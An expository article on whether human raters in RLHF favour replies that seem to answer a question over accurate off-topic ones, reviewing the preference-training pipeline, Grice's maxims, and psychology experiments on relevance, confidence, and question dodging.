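# Whether human raters prefer answers that look responsive to accurate answers that are off topic

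## What counts as a responsive answer, and what are preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of the text those models produce. Usually, a person called a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The stored choices are called preference data, and developers use them to make a model more likely to give the kind of reply that raters choose.

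One worry about human raters is that they give a reply more credit for seeming to address the question than for being true. They might, for example, prefer a reply that addresses the question but gets the facts wrong to one that is accurate but about something else. Experiments can test whether raters have this preference, but it is less obvious than it seems that the preference would be a mistake.

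### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model is first trained to continue text, which doesn't by itself make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a model at this stage might continue with another quiz question, "What is the capital of Germany?" In another example from the book, a large model called Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Much of its output is true but very little is relevant: it names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law, and the weekday on which 2009 began.

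Developers deal with the worst of the problem before any rater compares anything. They train the model on example questions followed by good answers, and it begins to reply in the form of an answer. The comparisons come next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It runs like this:

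1. The model writes several replies to one prompt. A rater reads them and marks which is better. The developers store the prompt, the replies and the rater's order of preference.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such records. It takes in a prompt and a reply and gives back a single number. Training adjusts it until the replies that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the replies they passed over. (A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the gap between two numbers to the probability of a choice.)
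3. The language model writes new replies to further prompts, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then alters the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Ouyang and colleagues had a team of 40 contractors, whose rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The final stage of training used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, an ordinary text-continuing model of the same size, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

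The stored record contains the rater's choice but not the reason for it, and one choice can combine several judgments. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters scored some summaries separately for coverage (how much of the important information they included), accuracy (whether the post really contained what the summary claimed), coherence and overall quality. A summary can score well on accuracy and badly on coverage by faithfully repeating a detail nobody needed. The comparisons used to train the reward model did not include these separate scores. Raters picked the better summary, and training rewarded whatever features tended to go with being picked.

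Those features may not be the ones the developers had in mind. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project in which raters and researchers meant different things by quality. The resulting model wrote summaries that the raters thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

A reply can also win a comparison without being correct. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often only clearer, safer, or less wrong than the one beside it. Both replies may be false. Correctness hardly matters for some prompts, such as Lambert's example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Such prompts are common. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, while about 15% were question answering. A conflict between responsiveness and accuracy is easiest to see in question answering, but it can arise in other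 tasks too.

Developers now often use another language model (an AI judge) instead of human raters to compare replies. In mathematics and programming, they can often check answers automatically, without using preferences. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the balance between human and AI judgements in their latest models is not public.

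### One question, four replies

Take a question with a settled answer: why does Earth have seasons? Here are four replies of roughly equal length.

| Label | Reply | Are its statements true? | Does it address the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive and correct | Earth's axis is tilted. Each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year, which brings longer days and more direct sunlight, and leans away six months later. | Yes | Yes |
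| Responsive but wrong | Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. Summer comes when the planet is closest to the Sun, and winter when it is farthest away. | The first is, the second is not | Yes |
| Accurate off-topic | An octopus has three hearts. Two of them pump blood through the gills, and the third pumps it around the rest of the body. | Yes | No, and plainly not |
| Near miss | The seasons follow Earth's yearly trip around the Sun. In the Northern Hemisphere, spring begins at the March equinox and summer at the June solstice. | Yes | No, it answers "When do the seasons begin?" |

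A reply is accurate if what it says is true, and responsive if it gives the kind of information the question asked for. The orbit reply is responsive because it offers a cause, which the question asked for, but it is wrong because Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. The octopus reply is accurate but doesn't address the question.

To describe a near miss, we also need the idea of apparent responsiveness, which is how much a reply seems to its reader to address the question. The solstice reply has high apparent responsiveness because it is about the seasons, mentions the Sun, and opens with a sentence that sounds like the beginning of an explanation, although it never gives one.

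"I don't know" can be true and on topic without being an answer, so it fits none of the four labels. Whether a reply is off topic or a near miss also depends partly on the reader. In eCampusOntario's linguistics textbook chapter *The Cooperative Principle*, a speaker is asked what extracurricular activities he did as a child and replies that his favourite food was chicken nuggets. The reply may well be true, and it is at least about his childhood. The chapter notes that a listener may try to make it relevant by supposing, for example, that he took cooking classes. The octopus example was chosen because it is hard to see how a listener could connect it to the question.

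### Relevance and truthfulness in conversation

The usual vocabulary for the distinction between responsive and accurate answers comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people treat talk as a cooperative activity and expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Under the maxim of quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and so avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack the evidence for.

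Grice illustrated failures of quality and relation with the example of making a cake. A helper who hands over salt when the cook needs sugar fails on quality, and one who hands over a good book while the cook is mixing ingredients fails on relation. The salt corresponds to the responsive but wrong reply, and the book to the accurate but off-topic one. Grice also mentions an oven cloth, which may be useful later but is not what the cook needs now. This is fairly close to a near miss, although the cook would not mistake the cloth for an ingredient.

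There is some reason to think Grice's theory treats inaccuracy as a worse failure than irrelevance. Grice suspected that the other maxims come into play only once a speaker meets the maxim of quality, and he later wrote that false information "is just not information". The linguist Christine Gunlogson builds on that remark in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*. She imagines Bob, who knows only that Corinne lives somewhere in the south of France. When asked where she lives, he replies "In Cannes." His answer is relevant and specific enough, but it is uncooperative even if it happens to be right.

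Bob's case involves a conflict between truthfulness and informativeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* also describes. He could answer "somewhere in the south of France", which is vague but both true and relevant. Because he has that option, the case doesn't show that a relevant falsehood is better than an irrelevant truth. Gunlogson also suggests that talk which ignores relevance is only a string of utterances, not a conversation. I can find nothing in Grice's maxims to establish whether a false answer is worse than an irrelevant one.

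### Two comparisons

The question of whether raters prefer answers that look responsive to accurate answers that are off topic combines two comparisons. The off-topic comparison is between a responsive but wrong reply, such as the one about the orbit, and an accurate but off-topic reply, such as the one about the octopus. The near-miss comparison is between a near miss, such as the solstice dates, and a real answer, such as the tilted axis. The orbit and solstice replies both look responsive, but only the orbit reply addresses the question.

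A rater needs different things to spot each fault. Anyone can see that the octopus has nothing to do with the seasons. Gunlogson similarly points out that a listener often cannot tell a false statement from a true one, so it can pass unnoticed, whereas it is hard to see how a completely irrelevant remark could. To catch the error about the orbit, a rater has to know some astronomy or look it up. Spotting the near miss takes no outside knowledge, but only a rater who compares the reply with the wording of the question will notice that "why" has become "when".

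The two comparisons therefore call for different evidence. For the off-topic comparison, an experimenter has to establish what the raters knew. A rater who believes the orbit story and picks it over the octopus answer thinks they have picked a responsive and correct reply. Their choice shows a gap in their knowledge of astronomy, not how they weigh relevance against truth. Only the choices of raters who know the reply is false can show that. For the near-miss comparison, the experimenter has to establish whether raters notice the switch of question, and whether they choose differently once someone points it out. Raters could be very good at rejecting the octopus answer and still fail to notice that the solstice answer addresses a different question.

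The off-topic comparison is probably also the rarer of the two. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on replies from the model they are training, or a closely related one. By then the model has already learned to give replies that look like answers, so errors and near misses seem much more likely than accurate but off-topic replies. If so, ordinary preference data contain few clean examples of the off-topic comparison, and researchers who want to study it will have to build the pairs themselves.

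### When the responsive reply is the right choice

A rater who knows that the orbit reply is wrong, but must choose between it and the octopus reply, still has decent reasons to choose the orbit reply. The octopus reply is no use to someone who asked about the seasons, and Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task. A wrong reply may also be partly usable. For example, a history answer that gets a date wrong by one year still contains most of what the asker wanted. Developers also want a model to learn to address the question.

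Another of their criteria is honesty, which rules out making up information or misleading the user, and this counts against the orbit reply. That reply leaves the asker with a false belief and no sign that it is wrong. After the octopus reply, the asker is still puzzled but can ask again. This difference may not matter much for a question about the seasons, but if the question were about the dose of a medicine, a useless reply would be far better than a wrong one.

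Preferring a false but on-topic reply is reasonable when the rater has noticed the error and has grounds to think it slight or harmless. It is a mistake when the rater believes the false reply, or notices a dangerous error and chooses the reply anyway because it is on topic. All of these cases appear in the preference data as a win for the on-topic reply.

The near-miss comparison is less open to dispute. If the real answer is correct, a rater who picks the near miss has chosen wrongly, because the asker is left without an answer and may think they have one. The main exception is an asker who worded the question badly and meant the neighbouring one. The rater's choice is harder to judge when the only real answer is wrong. The solstice reply at least contains nothing false, so a rater has a respectable reason to prefer it to the orbit reply.

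## Do listeners think a speaker who stays on topic knows more?

Listeners do think a speaker who stays on topic knows more, at least when the change of subject is obvious. In one set of experiments, participants rated a man as far more knowledgeable when his words addressed what the other person wanted to know than when he said the same words to someone with a different problem. They were judging a human speaker rather than a model's text, but the result is still relevant to raters, because someone who takes an off-topic answer as a sign of ignorance may also doubt the facts in it.

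Nobody in those experiments said anything false, so the results don't show that people prefer a relevant falsehood to an irrelevant truth. In other studies that did vary truth, people who recognised a falsehood gave the speaker no credit for it or thought worse of the speaker, while people who couldn't recognise it gave some credit.

### The same words in two conversations

Two co-workers, Kim and John, are talking about holidays. In one version, Kim wants to go skiing and is thinking of Austria, Switzerland or Italy. In the other, she wants a Caribbean holiday and is thinking of Antigua, Barbados or the Bahamas. In both versions, she says she doesn't know where to go, and John gives the same reply, that he has been to all these places and recently went to Zermatt, a Swiss ski resort. His reply is useful if Kim wants to ski but off topic if she wants a Caribbean holiday, although nobody has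 any reason to doubt its accuracy.

*The social cost of maxims violation*, a conference abstract, reports an early run of this design. Each of the 400 participants read one conversation and rated John from 1 to 7 on four questions. Two were about competence (how knowledgeable he is "in this conversation" and how competent he is as a person), and two were about warmth (how considerate he is towards Kim and how likable he is). John scored higher on both when his reply was relevant.

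Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania later ran three fuller experiments based on this design. In the first, they recruited 100 native English speakers online and analysed answers from the 86 who failed no more than one of 16 comprehension checks. Each participant read 16 conversations of this kind, with different characters and topics, mixed with 16 unrelated ones. The reply was relevant in some of the 16 test conversations and irrelevant in the others. The average scores were as follows.

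| Question about the speaker | On topic | Off topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable in this conversation | 5.68 | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| Competent as a person | 5.48 | 2.58 | 2.90 |
| Considerate in this conversation | 5.53 | 2.12 | 3.41 |
| Likable as a person | 5.42 | 3.13 | 2.29 |

The knowledge ratings for the two versions differ by more than half of the 7-point scale. In the Caribbean version, John tells Kim he has visited three beach destinations as well as Zermatt. That is more travel than he claims in the skiing version, yet listeners thought he knew much less.

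The effect also appeared in the earlier run, where each participant saw only one conversation, so exaggerated contrast between relevant and irrelevant speakers seen side by side can't fully explain it. The wording of the question is a more serious concern. "Knowledgeable in this conversation" could mean how much John knows, or how much useful knowledge he contributed. If some listeners took it the second way, they were correct to give the off-topic John a low score. The gap is smaller for competence as a person, which is harder to interpret as a question about his contribution, but it is still nearly three points.

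The researchers also varied how much John said. In half the conversations he only mentioned Zermatt, and in the other half he added that it had the best slopes and views of all the ski resorts he had been to. When he was on topic, the extra sentence raised his average competence score from 5.26 to 5.90. When he was off topic, the score went from 2.15 to 2.35, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the amount of information matters only once a speaker is relevant. Grice suspected something similar about truthfulness, as the previous section explained, but this experiment compared relevance only with the amount of information, so it doesn't show whether truthfulness also matters only once a speaker is relevant.

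### When the speaker can't help, or says why he won't

In the first experiment, John could have helped Kim but didn't. The second experiment, with 93 people in the analysis, kept only the off-topic replies and varied what John said about his experience. In half of the conversations he again claimed to have been to all the places Kim mentioned, and in the other half he said he had never been to any of them but still talked about Zermatt. Listeners might be more forgiving when he hadn't been to those places, because he had nothing more helpful to say.

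Listeners were more forgiving in most respects when John said he had never been to the Caribbean than when he said he knew it and could have helped. His average warmth score was 3.49, against 2.93, and his score for competence as a person was 3.43, against 2.85. But his score for knowledge in the conversation was 2.17 in both cases. The earlier conference abstract reports a similar pattern in a separate group of 200 people, where admitting inexperience raised warmth but had no effect on competence.

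The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Listeners were kinder to a speaker who couldn't help than to one who wouldn't, which should have raised all his scores, but he had also just admitted to ignorance, which should have lowered this one. That is plausible, but listeners may also have disbelieved the well-travelled John, since someone who had really been to Barbados would presumably mention it. Or they may have judged him by what he showed he knew and ignored what he claimed. The researchers didn't ask listeners whether they believed him, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

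In the third experiment, with 83 people in the analysis, John had always been to the places Kim mentioned and always changed the subject. Half of the time he first gave a reason: "But I really like skiing vacations." This raised his average competence score from 2.37 to 2.98. The gain was about the same for knowledge in the conversation as for competence as a person. His warmth score didn't reliably improve, which the researchers attribute to the reason being only about John's tastes, not Kim's. They predict that "I think you should consider skiing" would earn higher scores for both competence and warmth.

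A reason for changing the subject therefore helps a little, but John's 2.98 is still far below the 5.58 that on-topic speakers averaged in the first experiment. The two scores come from different groups of people, so we should compare them with some caution. Extra detail also helped in the third experiment, raising average competence from 2.56 to 2.79. That is almost the same as the 0.20-point gain for off-topic speakers in the first experiment, which was too uncertain to count there. Detail probably makes an off-topic speaker seem more competent, but by much less than it does for an on-topic speaker.

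As far as the listeners know, all of these speakers are telling the truth, so the researchers didn't test relevance against accuracy. To do that, they would have needed a version in which John tells the Kim who wants to ski that Zermatt is in Austria, and listeners who know it isn't. They could then have compared this John with the one who tells the other Kim the truth about Zermatt. John's change of subject is also obvious, and the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton found that listeners can miss a subtler one.

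### When some of the information is false

Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*, varied whether messages were accurate. In two online experiments with 801 people, they measured how thankful people felt towards a message's source, how competent they thought it was, and whether they would ask it for information in future. People rewarded the sources of more relevant messages in all three ways if they knew the message was accurate or found it plausible. When they knew it was inaccurate, they penalized the source more for a message that would have been more relevant if true.

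"Relevant if true" suggests a different idea of relevance from the one in the Kim and John experiments. It seems to describe how much a message would matter to its recipient, whether or not they had asked a question. A false report that the bridge ahead has collapsed is highly relevant in this sense to a driver who asked nothing. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to responsive answers, and it doesn't show whether people prefer a relevant falsehood to an irrelevant truth. It does count against the idea that people value relevance enough to forgive a falsehood they have noticed.

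People can reward the source of a message that sounds plausible without knowing whether it is true, so a false message can earn the same kind of credit as a true one. In the seasons example from the previous section, we would expect a reader who finds the orbit story plausible to reward whoever told it.

How easily a speaker can mislead listeners about what they know depends on what the listeners already know. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. They asked 100 "informants" to describe pictures from quiz categories such as basketball and *The Lord of the Rings*, and to answer 30 multiple-choice questions in each category. Another 160 people, the "evaluators", then read two informants' descriptions of the same pictures and chose who they thought would do better on the quiz. The evaluators also took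 quizzes so that the researchers could tell how much each of them knew about the subject.

Other people, who didn't know the purpose of the study, counted the specific statements in each description and checked whether they were true. One informant described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park". This counts as two specific statements, the first true and the second false, since Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park*. Another wrote "Orlando Bloom - long hair", which counts as only one because anyone can see the long hair in the photograph.

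Specific detail was a decent sign of knowledge. Informants who scored above 90% on the quiz made an average of 1.68 specific statements per picture, compared with 0.55 for those who scored below 50%. The length of a description was hardly related to how much the informant knew.

Bower and colleagues then fitted an equation to the evaluators' choices. It has one term for the number of specific statements, true or false, and a second term that subtracts something for the false ones. How much it subtracts depends on the evaluator's own quiz score, *k*, which runs from 0 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that such equations use for the odds of being chosen, the effect of one more statement is:

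- true statement: +0.32
- false statement: +0.32 − 0.36 × *k*

For a novice evaluator, who got half of the quiz questions right, a false detail comes to +0.14, a little under half the value for a true one. A true detail raised the odds that an informant would be chosen by about 38%, and a false one raised them by about 15%. For an expert evaluator, who got 90% right, the two parts of the second line cancel almost exactly, so a false detail made almost no difference.

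The experts were about right. When Bower and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to the informants' actual quiz results, a true detail was worth +0.22 and a false one −0.04. So an informant who named Stephen King as the author of *Jurassic Park* was about as likely to know about authors as one who left that detail out.

This is useful but limited evidence about what happens when raters don't know a subject. Only 14% of the specific statements were false, and these were the informants' own mistakes, which may have differed from their true statements in other ways. Every informant was also describing the picture in front of them, so the statements varied in truth but not in topic, the reverse of the Kim and John experiments.

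### Sounding certain

Besides specific detail, listeners respond to how sure a speaker seems, and in one large experiment this mattered more than whether the claim was true. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues tested a traditional philosophical account of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. They showed 1,295 American adults short descriptions of a man called Steve and asked whether he "knows" something, for example that a phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists, or that rising nitrous oxide emissions speed up climate change.

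Each participant read 16 descriptions that varied at random in whether Steve was confident or uncertain, whether the claim was true or false, how good his grounds were and whether he was open-minded. People were 42 percentage points less likely to say Steve knew when he was uncertain, and 18 points more likely to say so when the claim was true. The quality of his grounds made much less difference, with no reliable effect in the climate scenarios, and his open-mindedness had no effect.

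When Steve was confident and the claim was false, the estimated probability that people credited him with knowledge was between 47% and 50%. (In the discussion of the results, it is given as more than half.) When he was uncertain, but the claim was true and he had strong scientific evidence for it, the probability was 31%. The descriptions stated outright whether the claim was true, so participants weren't being fooled.

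The experiment shows that many people will say a man "knows" something they have just been told is false, if he is sure enough of it. This is limited evidence about how people judge answers, because Steve doesn't answer a question and the participants weren't choosing whom to ask. Ordinary English also explains part of the result, since it sounds strange to say that someone knows something he is unsure of, even if he turns out to be right.

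*How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* (Nguyen and Fox Tree, 2025) comes closer to a rater's situation, because its 245 student participants read a written answer to a factual question. In a mock online chat, somebody asked what fMRI, a type of brain scan, is and how it works. The answer was a correct explanation, the same in every version except for one word or short phrase. Some versions had a hedge such as "kinda" or "sort of", others had a booster such as "absolutely" or "certainly", and one had nothing added. The person answering was a professor, a teaching assistant or a classmate, depending on the group.

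Hedges made the speaker seem less knowledgeable. On a 5-point scale, the professor scored 3.93 with the plain answer and 2.75 with "sorta". Boosters didn't raise the score, although Nguyen and Fox Tree had expected them to. The professor who said "absolutely" scored 3.57, which was not reliably different from the plain answer, and "totally" made both professors and teaching assistants seem less knowledgeable. "Clearly" and "obviously" didn't make the speaker seem more knowledgeable either, and they made the speaker seem much less friendly.

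Each student read the same passage 12 times with only that word changing, which must have drawn attention to it, so a single "sorta" probably has a smaller effect in ordinary conversation. Still, hedging lowered the credit a speaker got and adding certainty didn't raise it, which suggests that people already take a plain statement as confident. The result for Steve may have a similar explanation. Fischer and colleagues compared a confident man with an uncertain one and had no neutral version, so the difference could be mostly due to people rating the uncertain man lower than they would a neutral one.

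So a speaker answering a question can seem less knowledgeable without saying anything false or going off topic. Someone who honestly says "it's sort of like this" may seem more ignorant than someone who is confidently wrong, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

### Fair evidence or spillover?

Listeners may have had a sensible reason to give John a low score. People who know about the Caribbean tend to talk about it when asked, and people who don't have more reason to change the subject, so an off-topic reply is some evidence of ignorance. A less flattering possible explanation is spillover, in which listeners disapprove of a speaker for ignoring the question and rate his knowledge lower as well, although the reply gives them little reason to.

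People are often good at working out what others know, which supports the sensible explanation. Evaluators in the study by Bower and colleagues picked the more knowledgeable informant 65% of the time from one picture description and 74% of the time from twelve, compared with 50% for guessing. Even someone who could see the informants' results on half of the quiz questions would correctly predict who did better on the other half only 79% of the time.

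Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, tested the reasoning behind such judgements. Participants learned that somebody had answered one trivia question correctly, and then predicted whether that person would get each of 14 others on the same theme right. Mercier and colleagues compared the predictions with those of a Bayesian model, which starts from a belief about how much people generally know and updates it in proportion to the strength of the new evidence:

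belief after the answer ∝ probability of that result, given the person's competence and the question's difficulty × belief before the answer

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In this model, a person is more likely to succeed the further their competence exceeds the difficulty of the question, though luck and lapses always play some part. Getting an easy question right therefore changes the estimate of their competence only slightly, while getting a very hard one right changes it a lot.

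The model fitted people's judgements well in the first two studies. The first reanalysed data from 848 people, and the model explained 90% of the variation in their average predictions, compared with 59% and 39% for two simpler rules. The second, with 772 people, added cases in which the person had got the first question wrong, and the model explained 89%. In a third study, 296 people chose which question they would put to the person next. The model fitted these choices less well, and a crude rule (ask something harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one) fitted them slightly better than the model did.

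These results make it more believable that listeners draw reasonable conclusions from what a speaker says, but they don't show that listeners did so with John. Mercier and colleagues told participants whether each answer was right or wrong, and no speaker in their studies went off topic.

We can, however, calculate what a Bayesian listener would conclude about him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Kim's colleagues know the Caribbean well. Of those who do, 90% would give her a relevant reply, and of those who don't, 30% would still give one. A relevant reply then raises the probability that a colleague knows the Caribbean from 50% to 75%, and an off-topic reply lowers it to 12.5%. This large gap comes from correct reasoning, so on these assumptions the judgments in the table above look reasonable.

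But John also says that he has been to all these places. If that convinces the listener that he is 95% likely to know the Caribbean, an off-topic reply should lower that figure only to about 73%. If he says he has never been there, and the listener starts from 10%, the same reply should lower it to below 2%. A listener who believes John should therefore think him much more likely to know the Caribbean in the first case, but listeners in the second experiment gave both cases 2.17.

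The sensible explanation fits the second experiment poorly unless listeners didn't believe that John had been to the Caribbean, thought that a visit teaches a person very little, or took the question to be about what he contributed to the conversation. Spillover fits better, since a listener can mark John down for being off topic without considering what he claims to have seen.

If there is spillover, it probably comes from the irrelevance itself rather than from listeners disliking John. If they had marked him down for knowledge because they disliked him, his knowledge score should have risen when he came across as warmer in the second experiment, but it didn't change. In the third experiment, his reason for changing the subject raised his competence rating without reliably raising his warmth rating.

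A further experiment could settle much of this by showing listeners that John scored 95% on a quiz about the Caribbean, then having him talk about Zermatt. Reasonable listeners would still think him rude or distracted, but they should no longer think him ignorant. Researchers could also test whether people who stay on topic know more, as Bower and colleagues did for people who give specific details. For now, relevance seems to be some evidence of knowledge, but listeners probably give it too much weight.

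A rater has less excuse than a listener for this kind of inference. John's listeners had to guess what he knew, whereas a rater can read the reply and often check what it says. The octopus reply may be a reason to doubt that its writer understands the seasons, but not that an octopus has three hearts. Some raters of model replies have scored off-topic replies as less factual, a mistake that John's listeners may not have made.

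## When do people fail to notice that a question was not answered?

People often fail to notice when a speaker answers a similar question instead of the one he was asked. In one experiment with a mock political debate, only 39% of listeners could pick out the real question afterwards. When the experimenters kept the question on screen, 88% could. Raters normally have the prompt in view too, so they should notice more of these substitutions than listeners who couldn't see the question. But the experiments tested whether listeners remembered the question, and a person can remember a question without noticing that the answer doesn't address it.

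### One speech, three questions

The debate comes from *The Artful Dodger* (2011), where the psychologists Rogers and Norton report four studies that use the same script. The first speaker answers a question about education. The second then gives a speech about the cost of health care, which stays the same while the question before it changes. The speech answers the question when it is about health care, but addresses a related topic without answering the question when it is about "the rising drug problem in America".

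The speech sounds responsive whatever the question. It opens with "I am glad you asked me about this", and near the end the speaker gives his "main concern", which echoes the wording of the question. He doesn't use the words "health care" until the ninth of eleven sentences. Before that he talks about insurance, costs and "care", so a generous listener could think he was about to discuss treatment for addiction.

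In the first study, 333 people watched a four-minute video of the debate online. They then chose the second speaker's question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror. Among those told only to pay attention, 88% chose correctly after the real answer and 39% after the near miss.

Rogers and Norton asked a second group to think about how much they liked the speakers, and only 25% of this group recalled the drug question after the near miss. They told a third group to check whether the speakers were answering the questions, and 69% of that group recalled it. Nearly a third therefore got the question wrong even though they were looking out for a dodge. Across the three groups, 40% of the people who saw the near miss said the question had been about health care.

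The second study added a version in which the question was about the War on Terror, so the answer was plainly off topic. In a computer lab, 243 people listened to a recording. They rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and capability, and Rogers and Norton combined the four ratings into one score.

| Question before the speech | Kind of answer | Listeners who recalled the question | Average rating |
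|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Real answer | 82% | 3.46 |
| The drug problem | Near miss | 54% | 3.28 |
| The War on Terror | Plainly off topic | 70% | 2.75 |

The near-miss answer barely changed the speaker's score, since the difference between 3.46 and 3.28 could easily be chance. The plainly off-topic answer lowered it, much as changing the subject hurt John in the experiments about holidays. But capability is only one of the four things in this score, so listeners may have trusted or liked the speaker less without thinking he knew less.

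The third study, with 275 people, tested whether a speaker does better to dodge a question than to answer it badly. In a new version of the video, the speaker answered the question he was asked, but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners rated him 2.78, lower than when he fluently answered a similar question (3.24) or fluently answered the one he was asked (3.31).

In the fourth study, 288 people watched the debate, and half of them saw the text of each question on screen while the speaker answered. The text disappeared before everyone took the same multiple-choice test. After the near miss, 88% of those who had seen the text recalled the question, compared with 39% of those who hadn't. Rogers and Norton collected no ratings in this study, so we don't know whether the viewers who saw the text also thought less of the speaker.

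All four studies found worse recall after the near miss, but the size of the effect varied widely. Without special instructions or text on screen, the share of people who recalled the drug question was 39%, 54%, 67% and 39%. The first and third studies used the same video, yet their results were 39% and 67%. The 39% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people in general fail to notice a near miss.

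### Attention or memory?

According to Rogers and Norton, listeners can miss an unanswered question because they expect a speaker to be relevant, as Grice argued, and so give him the benefit of the doubt if his answer is close enough to the question. Listeners also have limited attention and use much of it to decide whether they like and trust the speaker, which leaves less for comparing his answer with the question. Rogers and Norton compare this to a well-known experiment in which people who were counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

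The first study gives this explanation some support. If people judge speakers by default, listeners with no task should do about as badly as listeners who were thinking about how much they liked the speakers. The two groups' scores, 39% and 25%, were not reliably different. But each group had only about 50 people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

The improvement in the third group is also hard to interpret, because Rogers and Norton told these listeners that they would later have to answer questions about what the speakers had been asked. This gave them a reason to memorise the question, whether or not they compared it with the answer. Showing the question on screen would also help them remember it.

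Forgetting could explain much of the main result. Suppose some listeners forget the question during the speech and later infer it from the answer. They would choose health care in either group, which is correct after the real answer but wrong after the near miss. The test would therefore detect forgetting only in the near-miss group, even if both groups forgot equally often.

The question is easy to work out from the speech. When 48 other people read the speech without having seen any question, 94% matched it to health care. This shows, as Rogers and Norton argue, that the speech is clearly about health care. It also means that some of the 88% who correctly identified the question after the real answer may have forgotten it and inferred it from the speech.

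Forgetting doesn't easily explain why more listeners recalled the War on Terror question than the drug question in the second study, because neither could be inferred from a speech about health care. Perhaps the obvious mismatch between terrorism and health care made people notice the question, and so remember it. Terrorism may also be a more memorable topic than drugs. Rogers and Norton accept that memory may play a part and call for more research on the cause.

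Another result from the second study casts doubt on recall as a measure of noticing. After the plainly off-topic answer, listeners who remembered the question rated the speaker lower than those who didn't, with a correlation of −0.49 between recall and rating. After the near miss, the correlation was only 0.08. More than half of these listeners remembered the question about drugs, but they didn't rate the speaker lower for talking about health care instead.

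If people penalise dodges they notice, the listeners who remembered the drug question should have given lower ratings. Perhaps they didn't notice that the speech failed to address it, or perhaps they noticed and didn't mind. The results fit either explanation. A rater with the prompt on screen doesn't need to remember the question, but could still fail to notice that an answer narrowly misses it, or notice and not mind.

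### When people notice and when they object

Later experiments on question dodging used different designs, so they don't directly replicate the debate studies. In *Effects of Dodging Questions*, Clementson (2018) found viewers less forgiving. According to Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Clementson filmed a reporter questioning an actor, who played a politician, on several topics. In some versions the politician answers every question, and in others he responds to one question by changing the topic or saying "no comment". Both dodges made viewers trust him less, among 200 students and among another 200 people with an average age of 57.

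This seems to conflict with the result for the near miss, unless the politician's change of topic was obvious. His straight answers to the other questions may also have made the dodge easier to notice. Supporters of either main American party were more likely than unaligned viewers to notice the change of topic, while stronger Republicans were less likely to notice the "no comment".

Fradera points out that noticing a dodge could lower trust, but people may also be slower to spot a dodge by somebody they already trust. Clementson's further analysis suggested some influence in both directions. If so, people who noticed a dodge rated the speaker's trustworthiness low partly because they trusted the speaker less to begin with.

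Whether people report a problem also depends on how researchers ask. Clementson and Xie (2022), in *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, showed 294 American voters an interview with a presidential candidate who was either honest or deceptive. Most voters didn't mention deception when they listed their thoughts afterwards, but they reported distrust and suspicion on rating scales. The scales may have brought out doubts the voters already had, or prompted new ones. Asking raters directly whether a reply answers the prompt could have the same two effects.

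People can also see dodges that aren't there. Scientific American reports an analysis by Clementson of American presidential debates from 1996 to 2012, in which candidates accused each other of dodging 51 times. The accused candidate had gone off topic in only about a third of these cases, and even then had mentioned the topic of the question. Candidates have reasons to accuse their opponents, so we can't infer much from this about how often a neutral listener would be wrong. But telling people to look for dodges might make them reject real answers as well as near misses. The debate studies wouldn't have detected this, because they tested only whether people could recall the question.

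Even when everyone notices a dodge, it may do the speaker little harm. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2020), in *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, ran experiments on people who answer a question with another question. For instance, a job applicant who has no other offers might respond to "Do you have any other offers?" by asking "Are you planning to make me an offer?" Across eight experiments, deflecting this way damaged trust and liking less than openly declining to answer.

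A summary by Bitterly's university, HKUST (2022), describes Bitterly's experiment with the sale of a painting. Participants played the seller, who could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection. When the seller asked about this, the buyer admitted it, refused to say, lied, or asked, "How much do you want for this piece?" Buyers who replied with the question paid less than honest buyers, and sellers liked and trusted them more than buyers who refused to answer. Buyers who lied paid even less, but sellers trusted them much less after discovering the lie.

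The proposed explanation is that sellers thought the buyer wanted information and wasn't trying to hide any. Bitterly and Schweitzer describe this as a paradox in their 2017 poster on the project. The buyer breaks the norm of answering direct questions, and gets away with it because the seller follows that norm and answers the buyer's question.

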